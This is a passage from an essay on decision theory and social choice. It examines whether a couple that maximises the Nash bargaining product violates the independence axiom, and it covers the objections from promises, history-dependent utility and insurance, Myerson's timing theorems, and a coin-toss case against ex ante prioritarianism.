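This argument is hard to apply to the Nash product. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that a 50% chance of a prize can be worth more than half as much as the prize. In the Nash product it is worth exactly half as much, because each agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Bob therefore gets no value from having had a chance if he loses. A defender of the product has to say that giving everyone a chance is valuable to the group, even if it isn't valuable to the person who loses.

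*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) questions whether losing out over time shows that an agent is irrational. If an agent cares about its prospects for their own sake, and not only for the outcomes they might lead to, a bad outcome doesn't prove it irrational. This argument helps defend the couple if fair prospects are part of what they want, but it helps less with the trader's fee, which left both of them with worse prospects as well.

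### Can we describe the couple differently?

Several critics think that the couple don't break the independence axiom after all, or wouldn't need to.

One objection is that a promise changes the outcomes. After the job falls through, the couple are choosing between Atlanta and "Boston with Alice upset", because Bob would be going back on his word. With the numbers in the table, they choose Atlanta if the broken promise lowers Alice's utility by more than 0.1, since Boston's product then falls below 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

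However, a promise can explain why the couple keep to the plan but not why they made it. They preferred Atlanta as their second choice before making any promise, and that preference already violates the axiom. In the version where they never discussed the two cities, they made no promise at all.

A second critic suggested giving the couple a single utility function that takes the job offer into account. "Atlanta after Bob was turned down" would then be a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never a job", and could have a higher utility. This would make the couple ordinary expected-utility maximisers who care about what has happened to them.

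This can reproduce the choice in Garrabrant's story, but knowing that Bob was turned down isn't enough to determine the couple's second choice. If he had a 20 per cent chance of getting the job, the best second choice would be Boston, with a product of 0.272 against 0.246 for Atlanta. If he had an 80 per cent chance, it would be Atlanta. In both cases Bob is turned down and the couple choose between the same two cities, so a utility function that depends only on what happened would have to rank the cities the same way.

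We could also include in each outcome how likely the job had been, but, as we have seen, any way of scoring lotteries can be turned into expected utility like that. With this utility function, the agent's preferences would still depend on its own probabilities, which is what the critic found strange.

The third and most practical objection is that Bob could, in effect, take out insurance with Alice. They would name Boston as their second choice, and he would compensate her if they ended up there. Alice would need at least 0.2 in compensation to do as well in Boston as in Atlanta, and Bob could give up as much as 0.3 and still do as well in Boston as in Atlanta. If he could transfer 0.25 to her without loss, she would expect 0.45 overall and he would expect 0.87, which is better for both than the plan with Atlanta.

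Insurance also removes the reversal. If transfers are one to one, the couple choose Boston whatever the chance of California, because its total is 1.0 and Atlanta's is 0.9. But if Bob compensates Alice only when they are in Boston, at least two thirds of what he gives up has to reach her for this to work. If too much is lost in the transfer, as Garrabrant assumes, the objection doesn't apply.

### Deciding before or after the news

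If the couple wait until they hear about the job, they will choose California if they can and Boston otherwise. Alice then expects 0.40 and Bob 0.92. If they decide now, Alice expects 0.44 and Bob 0.86. So the Nash product gives different results depending on when they use it.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied which rules avoid this and proved two theorems. The first shows that only utilitarian rules, which maximise a weighted sum of utilities, are efficient and also satisfy a linearity condition. The condition amounts to requiring that it makes no difference whether the group chooses before or after the uncertainty is resolved.

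The second theorem replaces linearity with a weaker condition, concavity, which lets the timing matter as long as nobody loses by deciding early. It also requires independence of irrelevant alternatives. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules remain. The egalitarian rule satisfies concavity because if everyone gains equally in each situation, everyone gains equally on average, and a group that plans ahead can reach that average or do better.

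The Nash product is efficient and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so by Myerson's second theorem planning ahead must make somebody worse off in some cases. The couple's decision is one such case, since Bob loses 0.06 if they decide now.

People who use the Nash product may therefore disagree about when to use it. Alice wants to settle the matter today and Bob wants to wait. If he is free to wait, she has nothing to offer him, because waiting gives him 0.92, the most he could expect from any plan. The plan with Atlanta is fair only if both have already agreed to bargain over plans, and Bob has a reason not to agree.

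Peitler describes a 2018 paper by Baris that adapts Myerson's first theorem to rules that ignore the units of utility, and arrives at relative utilitarianism. In the couple's case, this rule has the same problem as the Nash product, because its scale depends on the options, which change when the job falls through. Without the job, Boston scores 1.67 and Atlanta 1.50. But when the couple compare plans, the one with Atlanta scores slightly higher, at 1.668 to 1.667, so the ranking flips. A weighted sum avoids such reversals only if its weights stay the same when the options change.

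### When everyone loses

In the couple's timing problem, Alice's and Bob's interests conflict. In other cases, a group that decides one step at a time makes all its members worse off, even without a trader to exploit it. Philosophers have used a case like this against ex ante prioritarianism, the view that we should give extra weight to people whose expected well-being is low. An ex ante prioritarian applies a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's expected well-being, then chooses the option with the highest total. If the function is the logarithm, this is the same as maximising the Nash product with equal weights and zeros at 0.

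Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and Alice and Bob can then either do nothing or take an action. The action helps one of them and hurts the other, and the coin toss determines which one it helps.

| Choice | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the action after heads | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Take the action after tails | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

If they must choose between taking the action and doing nothing after the toss, they maximize the Nash product by doing nothing whichever way the toss comes out, and each gets 1. If they always took the action, each would get 1.8 or 0.5 with equal probability, which is 1.15 on average. Before the toss, both would prefer that to the result of following the rule.

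The original argument covers every prioritarian function of this shape, since we can always choose gains and losses that produce the same result. But it considers only fixed choices, and a group that uses the Nash product can also draw lots. After heads, the best lottery selects the action with a probability of 37.5 per cent, which gives Alice 1.3 and Bob 0.81. After tails, the numbers are reversed. Before the toss, each of them now expects 1.06, which is better than 1 but worse than 1.15, so lotteries reduce the problem but don't remove it.

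Sophistication doesn't help either, because even if Alice and Bob foresee what they will do, they have no earlier choice to change. They can reach 1.15 only if they make a plan before the toss and keep to it.

If they do, the objection no longer applies, because the plan with the largest Nash product is efficient, meaning that no other available plan would give everyone more. The argument therefore works against a group that applies the Nash product at every step rather than once to a whole plan.

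The objection's defenders respond by asking why a group should care about what people could expect at some past moment, and which moment it should use. The moment of an agent's first choice doesn't work, because one person might have to decide after heads and another after tails. If each starts planning only when that decision arrives, neither has a plan from before the toss. The beginning of time would be the same for everyone, but then we would need to know what people could expect before it was certain that they would ever exist.

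A couple or a company can reasonably plan from the day they agreed to cooperate. A person has no such day, because their goals didn't come together through an agreement. They can still choose a date and plan from it, but as the Denver example shows, the choice of date can decide which goal prevails.

A group that keeps to its plan also stops giving priority to the worse off. If the coin lands heads, Alice and Bob take an action that raises her from 1 to 1.8 and lowers him from 1 to 0.5. The result is certain by then, and a prioritarian should object to it. Someone who uses the Nash product as a fair way to reach an agreement can reply that Bob accepted this risk in return for an equal chance of being the one who gains. That reply isn't open to someone who likes the product because it protects whoever is doing badly, and they would have to give up either the protection or the plan.
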